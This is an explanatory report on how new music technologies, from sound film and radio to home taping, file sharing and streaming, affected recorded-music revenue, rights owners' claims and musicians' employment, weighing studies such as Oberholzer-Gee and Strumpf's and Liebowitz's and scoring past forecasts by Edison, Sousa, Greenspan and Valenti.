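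Little is known about how YouTube money is divided after it reaches the label. "Timber", a song by the rapper Pitbull, has more than 1.5 billion views there. Its harmonica player, Paul Harrington, originally got a flat fee of $1,000. He filed a claim for more after a fellow musician, who was also a lawyer, told him that a royalty agreement overrode the flat fee.

### Which challengers survived

Two of the six best-known internet challengers, YouTube and Spotify, survived to make a lasting profit, while Napster, MP3.com, Grokster and LimeWire did not. This rate overstates challengers' success because the list omits other file-sharing services that closed, such as BearShare and WinMX, and includes Spotify, which was a latecomer.

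A stricter forecaster would count only the first prominent service of each kind. Napster and MP3.com failed. The labels' own subscription services, pressplay and MusicNet, sold poorly and had new owners by 2005. YouTube succeeded. That makes one success in four, if the labels' services count as a single case.

Licences from record labels seem to have helped companies capture value. Spotify had licences from the major labels when it launched, and YouTube signed a deal with Warner within about 16 months of opening to the public. MP3.com raised more than $370 million from investors in 1999 but had no licence for the recordings it stored, and it lost in court in 2000. But a licence was not enough for Rhapsody, which had deals with all five major labels nine years before Spotify reached the United States and never became dominant. Rhapsody arrived before smartphones and fast mobile networks, and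 it had no free version.

Winning in court did not guarantee profits either:

- Sony won the right to sell the Betamax in 1984, but VHS, a rival format from JVC, took the market.
- The maker of the Rio won the case that kept MP3 players free of the levy, and then Apple launched the iPod.
- MP3tunes won the main ruling on online storage in 2011, but Apple, Google and Amazon built the services that people used.

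Competitors can easily use a favourable ruling, because it changes the law for them too and they don't pay the legal fees. Teece had this kind of imitation in mind. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating a company's legal victory as a sign that the company itself will profit.

Existing rights owners did much better than the challengers. Composition owners ended up with a claim on the money from seven of the eight technologies in the reference class, if licensed downloads stand in for file sharing. The exception is home taping, where the levy came late and raised almost nothing. Labels gained a claim for their recordings in four of six cases (sampling, downloads, streaming and uploads), or five if digital radio counts. The six cases exclude piano rolls and records, where the owners of recordings were not asking a newcomer for payment.

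Performers had the weakest position. By law, they get a share of royalties only from digital radio and the 1992 levy. For everything else, their share depends on their contract with a label or on whether they own their recordings.

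## What happened to music revenue?

The shares in the last section matter less if total revenue shrinks. Adjusted for inflation, US recorded-music revenue has had three deep slumps since 1921, and the industry blamed a new technology for each.

| Slump | Technology blamed | Fall in real revenue | Years of decline | Back at the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1933 | Radio | About 92% | 12, with a partial recovery in between | About 1945 |
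| 1978–1983 | Home taping | 35% | 5 | Late 1990s |
| 1999–2013 | File sharing | 70% | 14 | Not by 2025 |

The first row uses rough historical estimates of retail sales. The other two use figures from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body for US record labels.

### Radio and the Depression

Americans bought about $106 million worth of records in 1921, $59 million in 1925, $75 million in 1929 and $6 million in 1933. In real terms, sales fell 43% from 1921 to 1925, rose 30% by 1929, and then fell almost 90% by 1933.

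Radio probably contributed to the first fall, because it offered free music at home. But record sales recovered while radio was spreading fastest, from fewer than 3 million American homes in 1925 to more than 10 million by 1929. Records also improved in those years, as labels began recording with electric microphones.

The Depression caused most of the later decline. Total consumer spending fell by about 40% in money terms between 1929 and 1933, while record sales fell by 92%. Records are easy to give up in hard times, and radio made that easier, but the two effects can't be separated using a single national series.

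### The home-taping slump

*The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) reports the 35% fall between 1978 and 1983 and associates it with the collapse of disco. The United States also had two recessions in those years, and buyers were moving from vinyl to cassettes.

Format changes may cause slumps even without copying. *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2016) argues that revenue peaks while people are buying their old music again in a new format, and falls when they finish. Vinyl was declining during the first slump and the CD during the second. This is a reasonable explanation for part of both falls, but it doesn't explain why buyers abandoned the older format. People stopped buying CDs partly because they could get the songs free.

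People kept taping music after the slump ended. *Copyright and Home Copying*, a 1989 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, includes a survey in which about 40% of people aged ten and over had taped music in the past year, compared with 20% in the government study around 1980. The two surveys may not have asked the same question, but taping was clearly still common after years of growing record sales, so it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the slump. It may still have weakened the recovery by reducing the labels' sales.

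The 1989 survey also found that people who taped bought more recordings than people who did not. This does not show that taping increased sales, since keen listeners tape more and buy more. Almost every study of file sharing has the same problem.

### The fall after Napster

Real US revenue was 31% below its 1999 level by 2005, 64% below by 2009 and 70% below by 2013 (Liebowitz 2014, *How much of the decline in sound recording sales*). Revenue in the rest of the world fell by 62%, so the causes can't have been purely American.

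Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's 2016 article describes the slump after Napster as a fall of 30 to 40%, much like the one around 1980. In Liebowitz's figures, that is true only of the first six or seven years, and the whole fall was about twice as deep.

Lower prices accounted for part of the decline in revenue. Liebowitz counts ten single downloads as one album, and on that basis US unit sales fell by 52% between 1999 and 2009, while real revenue fell by 64%. Real revenue per unit therefore fell by about a quarter. After iTunes opened, listeners no longer had to buy an album to get one song. The 2008 recession also hurt sales.

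### What one download costs

The displacement rate is the number of sales lost for each unauthorised copy. A rate of 1 would mean that every download replaced a purchase, and a rate of 0 that none did. It says little about the damage to the industry until it is combined with the number of downloads:

$$\text{share of sales lost} = \frac{d \times D}{P + d \times D}$$

Here *d* is the displacement rate, *D* is downloads per person and *P* is purchases per person.

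The best-known estimate of downloading's effect on album purchases comes from *Piracy on the High C's* (2004). Rob and Waldfogel surveyed 412 students at four American universities and found that students bought about 0.2 fewer albums for each one they downloaded. In the year before the survey, the average student had downloaded 1.24 albums and bought 2.61. At that rate, the average student would have bought about 0.25 more albums without downloading, or 2.86 in total, so downloading cut purchases by about 9%.

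Liebowitz calculated that album sales nationwide had fallen by about 26% since 1999, so a 9% loss from downloading would account for about 35% of the decline. The same survey therefore supports three very different numbers: a displacement rate of 20%, a 9% loss of sales and a 35% share of the decline.

Much of the apparent disagreement about file sharing comes from confusing these measures. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's 2016 article gives 20% as a typical displacement rate and infers that most of the decline had other causes, but that inference requires an estimate of how much of the decline file sharing caused. The 30% that the article cites as a high displacement rate is the drop in a file sharer's chance of buying any music. Liebowitz had already criticized this confusion in the pair's earlier work.

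A low displacement rate is plausible because people download music they would not pay for. The students Rob and Waldfogel surveyed valued the albums they had downloaded at a third to a half less than those they had bought. Among 92 students in a more detailed survey, downloading cut spending on hit albums by an average of about $25 per student but was worth about $70 per student to them. College students in 2003 were not typical music buyers, so their displacement rate may not apply to the wider public.

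### A study that found almost nothing

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf obtained logs that nobody else had from two file-sharing servers for the last 17 weeks of 2002. The logs covered 1.75 million transfers, or about 0.01% of the world's downloads. They matched the American downloads to weekly sales of 680 albums.

A popular album attracts both buyers and downloaders, so a simple comparison makes downloading look good for sales. The study needed something that changed downloads without directly changing American demand, and it used German school holidays:

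1. German students supplied many of the files that Americans downloaded.
2. During school holidays, more of those students were online, which made files quicker to find and copy.
3. American downloads therefore rose for a reason unrelated to how much Americans wanted an album that week.
4. If downloads displaced purchases, American sales should have dipped in the same weeks.

The study found no measurable loss of album sales from file sharing. Across all its models, it ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, which is 3% of the 803 million sold in 2002 and less than a third of that year's 80 million decline.

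Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also reasoned that file sharing should have shifted album sales towards the summer, when students lose their fast campus connections, but the summer share was 37.0% before Napster and 37.2% after. They also found that households without a computer cut their CD spending by 43% between 1999 and 2004. This is weaker evidence against an effect of file sharing than it seems, because the households that still had no computer in 2004 were a different and probably poorer group than those without one in 1999, and they could also get copied discs from friends.

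Their preferred explanation was competition from other entertainment. Spending on DVDs and videotapes rose by more than $5 billion between 1999 and 2003, while album sales fell by $2.6 billion.

### The objections

Rob and Waldfogel objected that comparing albums week by week can hide lost sales. If two record shops sell the same album, almost nobody buys it twice, so each sale at one shop is a sale lost to the other. But sales at both shops rise and fall together as the album's popularity changes. The German holidays were meant to solve this problem, so the result depends heavily on whether they did.

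Liebowitz argued that they did not. Liebowitz (2017), in *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*, listed several faults:

- The study's average of 9.855 million students on holiday, out of 12.491 million, means that 79% were off school in a typical week. The school calendar suggests about a quarter of that share.
- The holiday data start a week earlier than the download data, so the study compared each week's downloads with the previous week's holidays.
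- German holidays could have affected about 0.14% of the files available to Americans, too few to detect.
- The logged downloads are erratic, jumping from 1,347 in one week to 12,051 in the next.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf answered some of these criticisms. They pointed out that German vocational students and young children also shared files, and that German charts were full of American and British music. They also reported a correlation of 0.49 between the downloads in their data and traffic on a university network. Liebowitz recalculated the figure from published numbers and got −0.68. He says that they never addressed the 79%, and according to *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, they have not released the download data. Without the data, outsiders can't tell how much the errors matter, so a forecaster should not put much weight on the near-zero result.

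Any study of this kind could also miss a general fall in music spending caused by file sharing. Some of Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's models remove everything that affects all albums equally in a given week. This correctly accounts for the rise in sales at Christmas, but if file sharing led people to spend less on music in general, the models would remove that too. They tested for this, partly by checking whether sales fell faster in the genres that people downloaded most, and found no sign of it.

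### Studies that found a large effect

*Measuring the Effect of File Sharing on Music Purchases* (Zentner 2006) uses a 2001 survey of 15,000 Europeans, in which people who regularly downloaded music were more likely to buy it. To try to remove the effect of musical taste, Zentner used people's internet skills and broadband access, which make downloading easier but should not make anyone like music more. The result then reversed, and Zentner estimated that file sharing cut the probability of buying music by 30% and that sales in 2002 would have been about 7.8% higher without it.

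Liebowitz (2005) compared record sales in 99 American cities before and after file sharing began and concluded that file sharing had caused the entire decline. In the version published as Liebowitz (2008), the estimated loss was about twice the actual fall, which implies that sales would otherwise have grown by about as much as they fell, or 3.6% a year. The study measures internet use rather than file sharing, so the estimate may include people who bought less music because they were spending their time online. To test for this, Liebowitz looked at television and radio and found that the internet had reduced their use by only 7 to 13%.

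He later used twelve studies that found harm to estimate the share of the decline caused by file sharing. The share was 100% or more in seven of them, and the average was slightly over 100%. The twelve studies come from only seven research teams, and Liebowitz's own team produced two of them. Averaging within each team first still gives about 100%. Counting Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf as an eighth team that found no effect would lower the average to 88%, and including other studies that found little effect would lower it further.

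The share of the decline can also exaggerate an effect. Zentner's modest estimate becomes about 190% of the decline because European sales had fallen by only 3.8% at that point. A share above 100% implies that sales would otherwise have risen, which is hard to know. Real US revenue had grown by about 75% in the 1990s after two decades with almost no sustained growth, so a forecaster in 1999 could reasonably have expected either more growth or a return to normal.

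### Why the estimates differ

The results also depend on what the researchers observed. Studies that track downloads of particular albums mostly find little or no displacement of sales, while studies that survey people usually find more. Researchers who tracked the clicks of more than 16,000 Europeans found that 10% more clicks on illegal download sites went with only 0.2% more clicks on legal shops.

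Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf suspect that the surveys miss changes in who is online. Early internet users differed from later ones, so comparing households with and without the internet over time partly compares different kinds of people. A 2013 study by Hong attributed the whole decline to file sharing before adjusting for this difference, and 20% of it afterwards. Liebowitz replied that the adjusted figure should be 40%, and that Hong got 20% by counting statistically uncertain effects as zero. His objection is fair, since those effects may not be zero.

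Studies of changes in the law avoid some of these problems, and Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf acknowledge that these studies tend to find short-term displacement. They add that governments may tighten the law because copyright owners are already gaining strength.

File sharing probably caused between half and all of the fall in music revenue up to about 2005. The lower end allows for the end of the CD boom and for competition from DVDs. The range does not extend to the full 70% fall, because more than half of that came after 2005, when few studies measured file sharing's effect and cheap single downloads and the recession were also reducing revenue.

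### Streaming and the recovery

Streaming also displaced sales. In a 2015 working paper, *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated that 137 plays on Spotify displaced the sale of one track. The industry earned about 82 cents from a track and 0.7 cents from a play, so for every 137 plays it lost about 82 cents in sales and gained about 96 cents from streaming. They judged the effect on revenue to be roughly neutral and also found that Spotify reduced piracy.

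Each play here displaced only about 0.007 sales, but there were so many plays that streaming could still eliminate most of the download market. What mattered for revenue was that each play paid something, whereas an unauthorised download paid nothing.

Revenue grew later, as subscriptions spread. WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* puts global revenue at $14 billion in 2014 and $29.6 billion in 2024, while Spotify grew from 15 million to 263 million subscribers. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) puts 2025 revenue at $31.7 billion, the eleventh consecutive year of growth, with 52.4% of that revenue coming from paid subscriptions. Adjusted for US inflation, revenue rose by about two-thirds from 2014 to 2025.

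Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026) reports that revenue passed $30 billion for the first time, but that figure is not adjusted for inflation. It also can't be compared with IFPI's older figures, such as $39.4 billion for 1996, which valued sales at retail prices.

Rosenblatt and Singer put the 1978 peak in US music revenue at $2.4 billion at wholesale prices, or almost $12 billion in today's money. Wholesale revenue in 2025 was $11.54 billion, according to AceShowbiz (2026), which is slightly less than in 1978 in real terms and more than a third less per person.

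US recorded music revenue may have returned to roughly its 1978 level in 2026. RIAA's *Mid-Year Recorded Music Revenue Report* (2026) shows first-half revenue of $5.97 billion, up 6.9%. The same growth in the second half would bring the year to about $12.3 billion. Physical sales made up 12% of revenue but almost 40% of the growth, with vinyl up 17.7% and CDs up 58.6%.

### The supply of new music

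Lower revenue could also have harmed listeners by reducing the number of good new records. Waldfogel tested this in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products* (2012). He built three indexes of quality, one from critics' retrospective lists of the best albums and two from sales and airplay of each year's music, adjusted for its age. None of the three showed a fall in quality after Napster.

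Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that the number of new recordings released each year tripled between 2000 and 2008. Recording and distribution had become much cheaper, so musicians needed less revenue to break even. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf add that new bands are so unlikely to succeed that somewhat lower sales would hardly affect their decision to start.

This means that a 70% fall in revenue is compatible with a growing supply of recordings that people value. Revenue may still affect supply, since costs fell at the same time and higher revenue might have led to even more good music.

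### Counting the outcomes

A consistent count compares real US recorded-music revenue when each technology became a mass medium with revenue about ten years later.

| Technology | Starting point | Revenue about ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Player piano | 1902 | No comparable series |
| Records | 1901 | Up, from a small base |
| Radio | 1924 | Down about 87% |
| Home taping | 1966 | Up |
| Sampling | Late 1980s | Up |
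| File sharing | 1999 | Down 64% |
| On-demand streaming | 2001 | Down 63% |
| User uploads | 2005 | Down 57% by 2013 |

Revenue fell after four technologies and rose after three, but the three internet cases share one slump, so there were only two separate falls. Dating streaming from Spotify's US launch in 2011 would change that case to growth, and a longer window for home taping would include the 1978 slump. The count supports only a rough estimate of around a half for the chance of a fall.

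The slumps give a better idea of severity. Revenue fell by a median of 70%, and the median slump length was 12 years. Revenue took about 24 years to regain its 1921 level and about 20 to regain its 1978 level. After 26 years, it had still not regained its 1999 level.

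## What happened to musicians' jobs and pay?

Even after radio arrived, most American musicians earned their living from live performance, so record sales are a poor guide to how they fared. A new technology can remove one kind of job, change the total number of working musicians, or change how they divide the income, and a forecaster should measure these effects separately. The evidence is best for the first effect, because sound film replaced theatre musicians within a few years and government investigators counted them.

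### Sound film and the theatre orchestras

Silent films had live accompaniment, from a lone pianist in a small cinema to 50 or more players in the grandest. By 1926 about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas, according to Allegro's *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010). They made up a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians, the main union. The country had 140 sound projectors in August 1927, but 13,128 of its 21,993 cinemas had sound by January 1931.

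The number of union musicians working in theatres fell by about half in two years, from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted them using the records of a defence fund into which members paid 2% of their income. In New York City the number fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

The Depression began during these layoffs, so some of the musicians would have lost their jobs anyway. To separate the effect of sound film from that of the Depression, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had hurt less than any other city of its size. Every cinema there had installed sound equipment. The figures below exclude a few relief players.

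| Washington theatres | Musicians before October 1930 | Musicians after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White theatres with stage shows | 78 | 61 | 22% |
| White theatres showing only films | 92 | 9 | 90% |
| Black theatres | 23 | 2 | 91% |

The white theatres all faced the same local economy. Those with stage shows still needed a band and kept about four-fifths of their musicians, while those that showed only films kept one in ten. Sound was clearly the main cause of the job losses in Washington. The Depression probably did more damage elsewhere, as managers cut costs by dropping vaudeville acts and the musicians who played for them.

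Every Washington cinema had sound by mid-1930, but the musicians' layoffs came all at once in October, when a new agreement between the union and the theatre owners took effect. Employment figures from that summer would have badly understated the technology's effect on jobs.

The bureau's investigator tried to trace 101 of the white musicians who lost their jobs:

| What they were doing in 1931 | Number |
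|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work in another field | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Some musicians did well out of the change. One pianist also ran an advertising business, which grew by more than half, and a musician who had been studying law went to work as a lawyer within a week. A more typical case was an organist on $62 a week who became the theatre's chief usher for $10, plus $15 for advertising work. Most of the musicians the investigator visited wanted to return to music.

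Radio was the main new source of work, but it paid much less than theatres had. One Washington station paid 81 musicians a total of $5,086 over four weeks in April 1931. That is about $63 each, less than most theatre musicians had earned in a week. The union's president estimated that only 500 to 600 musicians nationwide made a living from broadcasting.

Cinema chains told the bureau that they had hired more projectionists than the 10,000 or so musicians who had lost their jobs. This is hard to believe, because membership of the projectionists' and stagehands' union grew by only about 7,700 between 1926 and 1931. In Washington's unionised white cinemas, the number of people in the projection booths rose from 103 to 107. The main change there was in pay, as 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became licensed operators on $40 or more. Displaced musicians did not get the new projection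 jobs. Composers also gained, and *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of the period, reports that the Gershwins accepted $100,000 from Fox for their first sound picture.

Britain's figures are less complete. Izod reports in *Screen Tests* that 70 musicians were out of work in Scotland in September 1929, when 14 cinemas had sound. A year later, all but 27 cinemas had sound, and 480 to 500 musicians were out of work. In June 1931, 4,478 people in Great Britain were registered as unemployed musicians, but the Minister of Labour told Parliament that she had no information on how many had lost their jobs to sound film (Hansard, 1931). *When Squawkies Became Talkies*, a study of British cinemas from 1927 to 1933, concludes that the layoffs added to unemployment that the Depression had already caused.

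### Why the campaign against "canned music" failed

The union's first strikes against sound film went well, and in St. Louis in 1927 it won cinema musicians seven weeks of full pay without having to play. Strikes in Chicago, Seattle and other cities in 1928 did not stop the layoffs, and the union turned to advertising. By the end of 1928 it had raised $1.5 million through its tax on members. One advertisement showed an iron man ripping the strings out of a harp while a dog howled and an angel cried.

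The advertisements promoted live music over recordings, but weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Many people presumably came to hear the actors talk, so the rise doesn't prove that audiences preferred recorded music. But most cinemas had employed no more than seven musicians, and some only one, so for many people the alternative to a recorded orchestra was a piano.

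The owners also saved a lot of money. Sound equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, while an orchestra of 15 could cost close to $50,000 a year, so a large cinema could recover the cost in two to four months. A small cinema with three musicians on similar pay would have needed about 11 to 18 months, ignoring the cost of extra projectionists.

Theatre musicians had little bargaining power because theatre owners no longer needed them. Musicians who recorded film scores had more, because the studios could not make sound films without them. The union's New York local began picketing cinemas in 1936. In 1937 it proposed direct action against the studios and a ban on recording, but the national union refused, and the local gave up that July.

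### The recording ban and its fund

Five years later the national union banned recording after all. James Petrillo, its new president, wanted record companies to pay musicians for the use of their records on radio and jukeboxes. When the companies refused, he ordered members to stop making records from 1 August 1942, except for the war effort. The ban lasted more than 27 months.

According to Local 802 AFM's *The silence was deafening*, the union proposed in February 1943 that record companies pay it a fixed royalty on each record, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. The companies objected to paying into a fund that the union alone controlled, and asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back to work.

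The big companies could wait because they had spent the three months before the ban building up a stock of recordings (DownBeat, 2024) and could reissue old ones. Capitol, founded in 1942, had no such backlog and settled first, along with Decca. University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* notes that RCA Victor and Columbia held out. They did not settle until November 1944.

The companies agreed to pay fees into a special union fund, starting at a quarter of a cent per record, according to Motion Picture Herald (1944). At that rate, a record that sold a million copies would raise $2,500 for the fund. The publishers' two cents a copy was eight times as much.

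In *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016), Local 802 AFM estimates that the strike cost the musicians millions of dollars in wages, and complains that Petrillo had sole control of the money. The local represents New York musicians, many of whom made records, so it has a grievance against him. But Petrillo spent the money on live concerts, which was a more direct way to help players who had lost work to recordings than paying royalties to recording artists would have been.

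Petrillo's second ban, in 1948, changed who controlled the royalties. Variety (1948) reported in December that the record companies had agreed to pay the royalties to a trustee, Samuel R. Rosenbaum. The fund still exists, and the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* describes it as a fund for studio musicians, which does not match how Petrillo spent the early money. It also argues that the first ban sped up the decline of the big bands, which the war had already weakened, and helped singers replace them as the main attraction. If so, the union won a small royalty for live players but hurt one of their larger employers.

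### How many musicians were there in total?

The roughly 10,000 theatre jobs lost by 1931 equalled about 9% of the union's 1926 membership. A niche can therefore lose half its jobs in two years while the profession as a whole shrinks much less, or even grows.

Counting the whole profession is harder than counting theatre jobs because the total depends on who qualifies as a musician. The Washington musicians' union local had 748 members in 1931, but only 443 of them treated music as their main source of income, and only 210 of those 443 had permanent or temporary work as musicians.

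The most direct econometric evidence on musicians concerns radio. Mauri, in *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star*, compared American counties using the censuses of 1920 and 1930. A simple comparison could mislead, because counties where many people owned radios differed from others in many ways. Mauri used the ground itself to get around this:

1. AM radio signals travel further over some kinds of terrain than others.
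2. For each county, Mauri calculated the area of land from which a standard transmitter could reach it.
3. Counties with a larger area tended to have more radios, for reasons unrelated to local demand for musicians.
4. Any difference in the share of musicians that goes with this area is therefore probably an effect of radio.

In the simple comparison, radio appeared to reduce the share of musicians in the population. With the terrain method, the overall effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. Radio reduced the share of musicians in counties where more than 80% of people lived in towns and cities, but raised it where 30 to 40% of people did. Mauri attributes this to radio replacing live music in cities that already had plenty and creating a taste for it in places that had little.

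The method assumes that terrain affected musicians only through radio, which may not be true if flat and mountainous counties differed in wealth. The 1930 census is also a weak test of job losses because it recorded people's usual occupation, so an unemployed violinist might still have been listed as a musician.

Film actors are the closest comparison with theatre musicians because sound film disrupted both groups' work at the same time. *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (Hanssen, 2020) estimates the risk that a career would end for nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940. The risk was highest during the transition to sound. It was 30 to 50% lower in the silent era but only 10% lower once sound was established, which left it roughly 30 to 80% higher than in the silent era. Minor actors were affected as well as stars. These estimates compare periods, so the Depression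 may account for part of the difference.

Hanssen also found that many more actors had parts in feature films after sound arrived than before. Musicians' situation was different because a cinema with a recorded score did not need a pit orchestra, whereas sound films still needed actors, and the films' popularity increased demand for them. Still, the actors' case shows that an occupation can grow while the people already in it become more likely to lose their careers.

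Telephone operators also lost most of their jobs between the wars. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that automatic switching did not reduce the overall employment of later generations of young women, because clerical and service jobs replaced the lost ones. The women who were already operators suffered most. A forecast that total employment will recover can therefore be right even if the recovery does little for existing workers, such as a 56-year-old cinema violinist.

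Evidence on later technologies is much thinner. Petrillo believed that records had taken up to 60% of live jobs, but this was a campaigner's figure. For synthesizers and drum machines, the evidence consists mostly of objections. *Dream machine* (2026) cites press accounts of a 1982 motion by Britain's Musicians' Union to ban the synthesizer. The motion is good evidence that some musicians feared for their work, but it doesn't show how many session players lost work or how many new musicians cheap electronic instruments brought in.

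### Who earns the money

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that technology can create superstars. Many performers can make a decent living when each can reach only a few hundred people at a time, but when technology lets the best reach everyone, audiences move to them and the others lose work or pay.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, studied the spread of American television. Early stations mostly had to film live near their transmitters, so each new station gave local entertainers a much bigger audience. Koenig compared musicians, actors, dancers, athletes and other entertainers across 722 local labour markets between 1940 and 1970.

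A new local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers there who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all American earners. The number with middling pay fell, and the number with low pay rose. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a television signal, including places without their own station, though the decline could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 25%.

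The study's design is stronger than most in this field because an unplanned pause in licensing created a comparison group. In 1948 regulators found an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Places that had been next in line for a station showed no such changes in top pay or employment, so local economic trends are unlikely to explain the results. After videotape arrived in 1956, production moved to national centres, and by 1970 the places with early stations no longer had an unusual number of top earners. The study does not report musicians separately, so the effect on them may have been larger or smaller.

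Concert revenue also became more concentrated. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 26% of it in 1982 and 56% in 2003. He also suggested that file sharing gave performers more reason to raise ticket prices, because low prices had helped them sell albums that fans could now copy.

Krueger's figures cover ticket revenue before costs and leave out most small venues, so they may not reflect what ordinary working musicians earn. Higher ticket prices also don't help songwriters and session players who don't perform in public.

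## Which forecasts proved wrong?

The slumps in revenue and the loss of theatre jobs let us check what people predicted at the time. A forecast can be scored only if it predicts something measurable and either gives a date or depends on a condition that later came about. Many of the best-known predictions don't meet these criteria, so they count as unscorable even if they now look wrong.

### When the machines were new

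In *The Phonograph and its Future*, published in the North American Review in 1878, Thomas Edison predicted that the "main utility" of his phonograph would be letter-writing and other dictation, and he designed the machine for that. A businessman would speak onto a sheet of foil and post it, no longer needing a clerk to write the letter down.

Edison expected people to use the phonograph "liberally" for music, but music was the fifth of his headings, after books and education. He came closest to describing the record business in a passage on musical boxes, which he thought a machine that reproduced the voice of the soprano Adelina Patti might replace. Some of his minor predictions proved accurate, including recorded books, recorded speeches by famous people, and private telephone calls between numbered subscribers in New York and Boston.

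The only firm date in Edison's 1878 predictions was for a talking doll, which he said he could safely promise children for the coming Christmas. The doll went on sale in 1890. In 1888, he wrote in *The Perfected Phonograph* that his 1878 predictions were "now verified", but this was still a forecast because the public did not yet have the perfected machine.

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the bandleader John Philip Sousa thought it "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely", along with most music teachers. He expected village bands to vanish and asked whether Americans' throats would weaken and their chests shrink. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be scored. Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming* (2026) points out that player pianos did not put music teachers or concert pianists out of work, and that the young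 Fats Waller and Duke Ellington practised with them.

Sousa also warned that composers who received no payment for rolls and records would probably stop writing, or keep their work in manuscript. Congress gave them a right to payment three years later, so this forecast was never tested. Sousa had attended the June 1906 hearings on the copyright bill, and he admitted to being an alarmist with a personal interest. Warfield's *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (2009) treats the article as part of the campaign for that legislation, and adds that modern writers have often called Sousa a hypocrite because his band made so many recordings.

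The most useful early forecast gave a group, a number and a date. In September 1928 a press agency cabled from London that sound films would probably put two-thirds of Britain's cinema musicians out of work within two years, and the Auckland Star's *Tinned Music* (1928) printed the cable. Nobody seems to have counted the British losses, but the number of union musicians in American theatres fell by half over the next two years. If Britain was similar, the forecast was right about the direction and speed but overstated the size by about a third.

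According to the same cable, 50,000 American musicians would soon lose their jobs, but American cinemas had employed only about 22,000 musicians in 1926. The cable also gave the saving to cinemas as £1 million a year or more. Divided among 50,000 musicians, £1 million is £20 each, or less than $100 a year, whereas one Washington organist had been earning $62 a week.

The two-thirds figure may have come from a negotiation. The British union was asking cinemas to keep at least a third of their musicians, to supplement the recorded sound or stand in when the machinery broke down. If cinemas kept only that third, two-thirds would lose their jobs.

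### While the law was open

British record labels launched the slogan "Home Taping Is Killing Music" in 1981. *'Home taping is killing music'* (Bottomley, 2015) describes how trade bodies in Britain and the United States combined such publicity with lawsuits and lobbying. The slogan cannot be scored as a forecast because it gives no date and does not define what would count as killing music.

Warner's record group, in its lobbying paper *Position Paper on Home Taping of Records*, valued all the music that Americans taped in 1980 at $2.85 billion. An industry fact sheet sent to the White House in July 1982, now held by the Reagan Library (1982), estimated that taping cost the industry $800 million to $1 billion a year in lost sales. Together, the two figures imply that roughly a third of taping replaced a purchase.

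The economist Alan Greenspan, who later ran the Federal Reserve, produced the labels' most detailed estimates. Techdirt's *Alan Greenspan* quotes a government summary of his testimony. His 1985 calculation went roughly like this:

1. A survey suggested that about 40% of taping took the place of a purchase.
2. The average album cost $6.80 in the shops.
3. Lost sales in 1984 therefore came to about $1.5 billion, which is equivalent to some 220 million albums.

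He had estimated losses of $1.05 billion for 1981 and $1.4 billion for 1982. He told Congress that the number of new releases had fallen by almost half since 1979, that industry jobs had fallen from 29,000 to under 19,000, and that more taping would push both down further.

Taping stayed common, and the CD boom followed. Real revenue had stopped falling in 1983, so in 1985 Greenspan was forecasting that a decline would continue when it had already reversed, at least in revenue.

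Greenspan's estimate of lost sales held up better than his forecast. A contractor's analysis in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Economic Perspectives on Home Copying* (1989) also put the loss at about four in every ten albums taped, although it relied on what people said they would have done. A second contractor tried to measure the effect from people's behaviour but found the data too imprecise. The agency then published a dozen calculations to show how widely the results could vary with the assumptions. Greenspan may well have been right that each tape cost the labels money but wrong about where the industry was heading, because a new format earned the labels more than they lost to taping.

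On 12 April 1982 Jack Valenti, head of the film studios' trade body, told a House subcommittee that the studios would "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage" unless Congress protected them from the video recorder. He compared the machine's effect on film producers to that of "the Boston strangler" on a woman home alone. The Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) reprints long extracts from his testimony.

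Congress did not pass the charge Valenti wanted on recorders and blank tapes, and the Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, so his forecast had a fair test. By 1986 Americans were spending $4.4 billion a year to buy and rent videotapes and $3.8 billion on cinema tickets, according to Film Fetish. Valenti had testified that the recorder would devastate the market for prerecorded cassettes, but that market supported the studios for the next two decades.

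He also told the subcommittee that owners of the country's 2.4 million recorders might keep $3.2 billion worth of films in a year. He scaled up three days of recording by 250 households and priced every saved film at $50. (The extracts give 6.5 million films, but $3.2 billion at $50 each is about 65 million.) The total comes to about 27 films and $1,360 per household. Few families would have spent that much on films in 1982, so the figure is a poor measure of lost sales.

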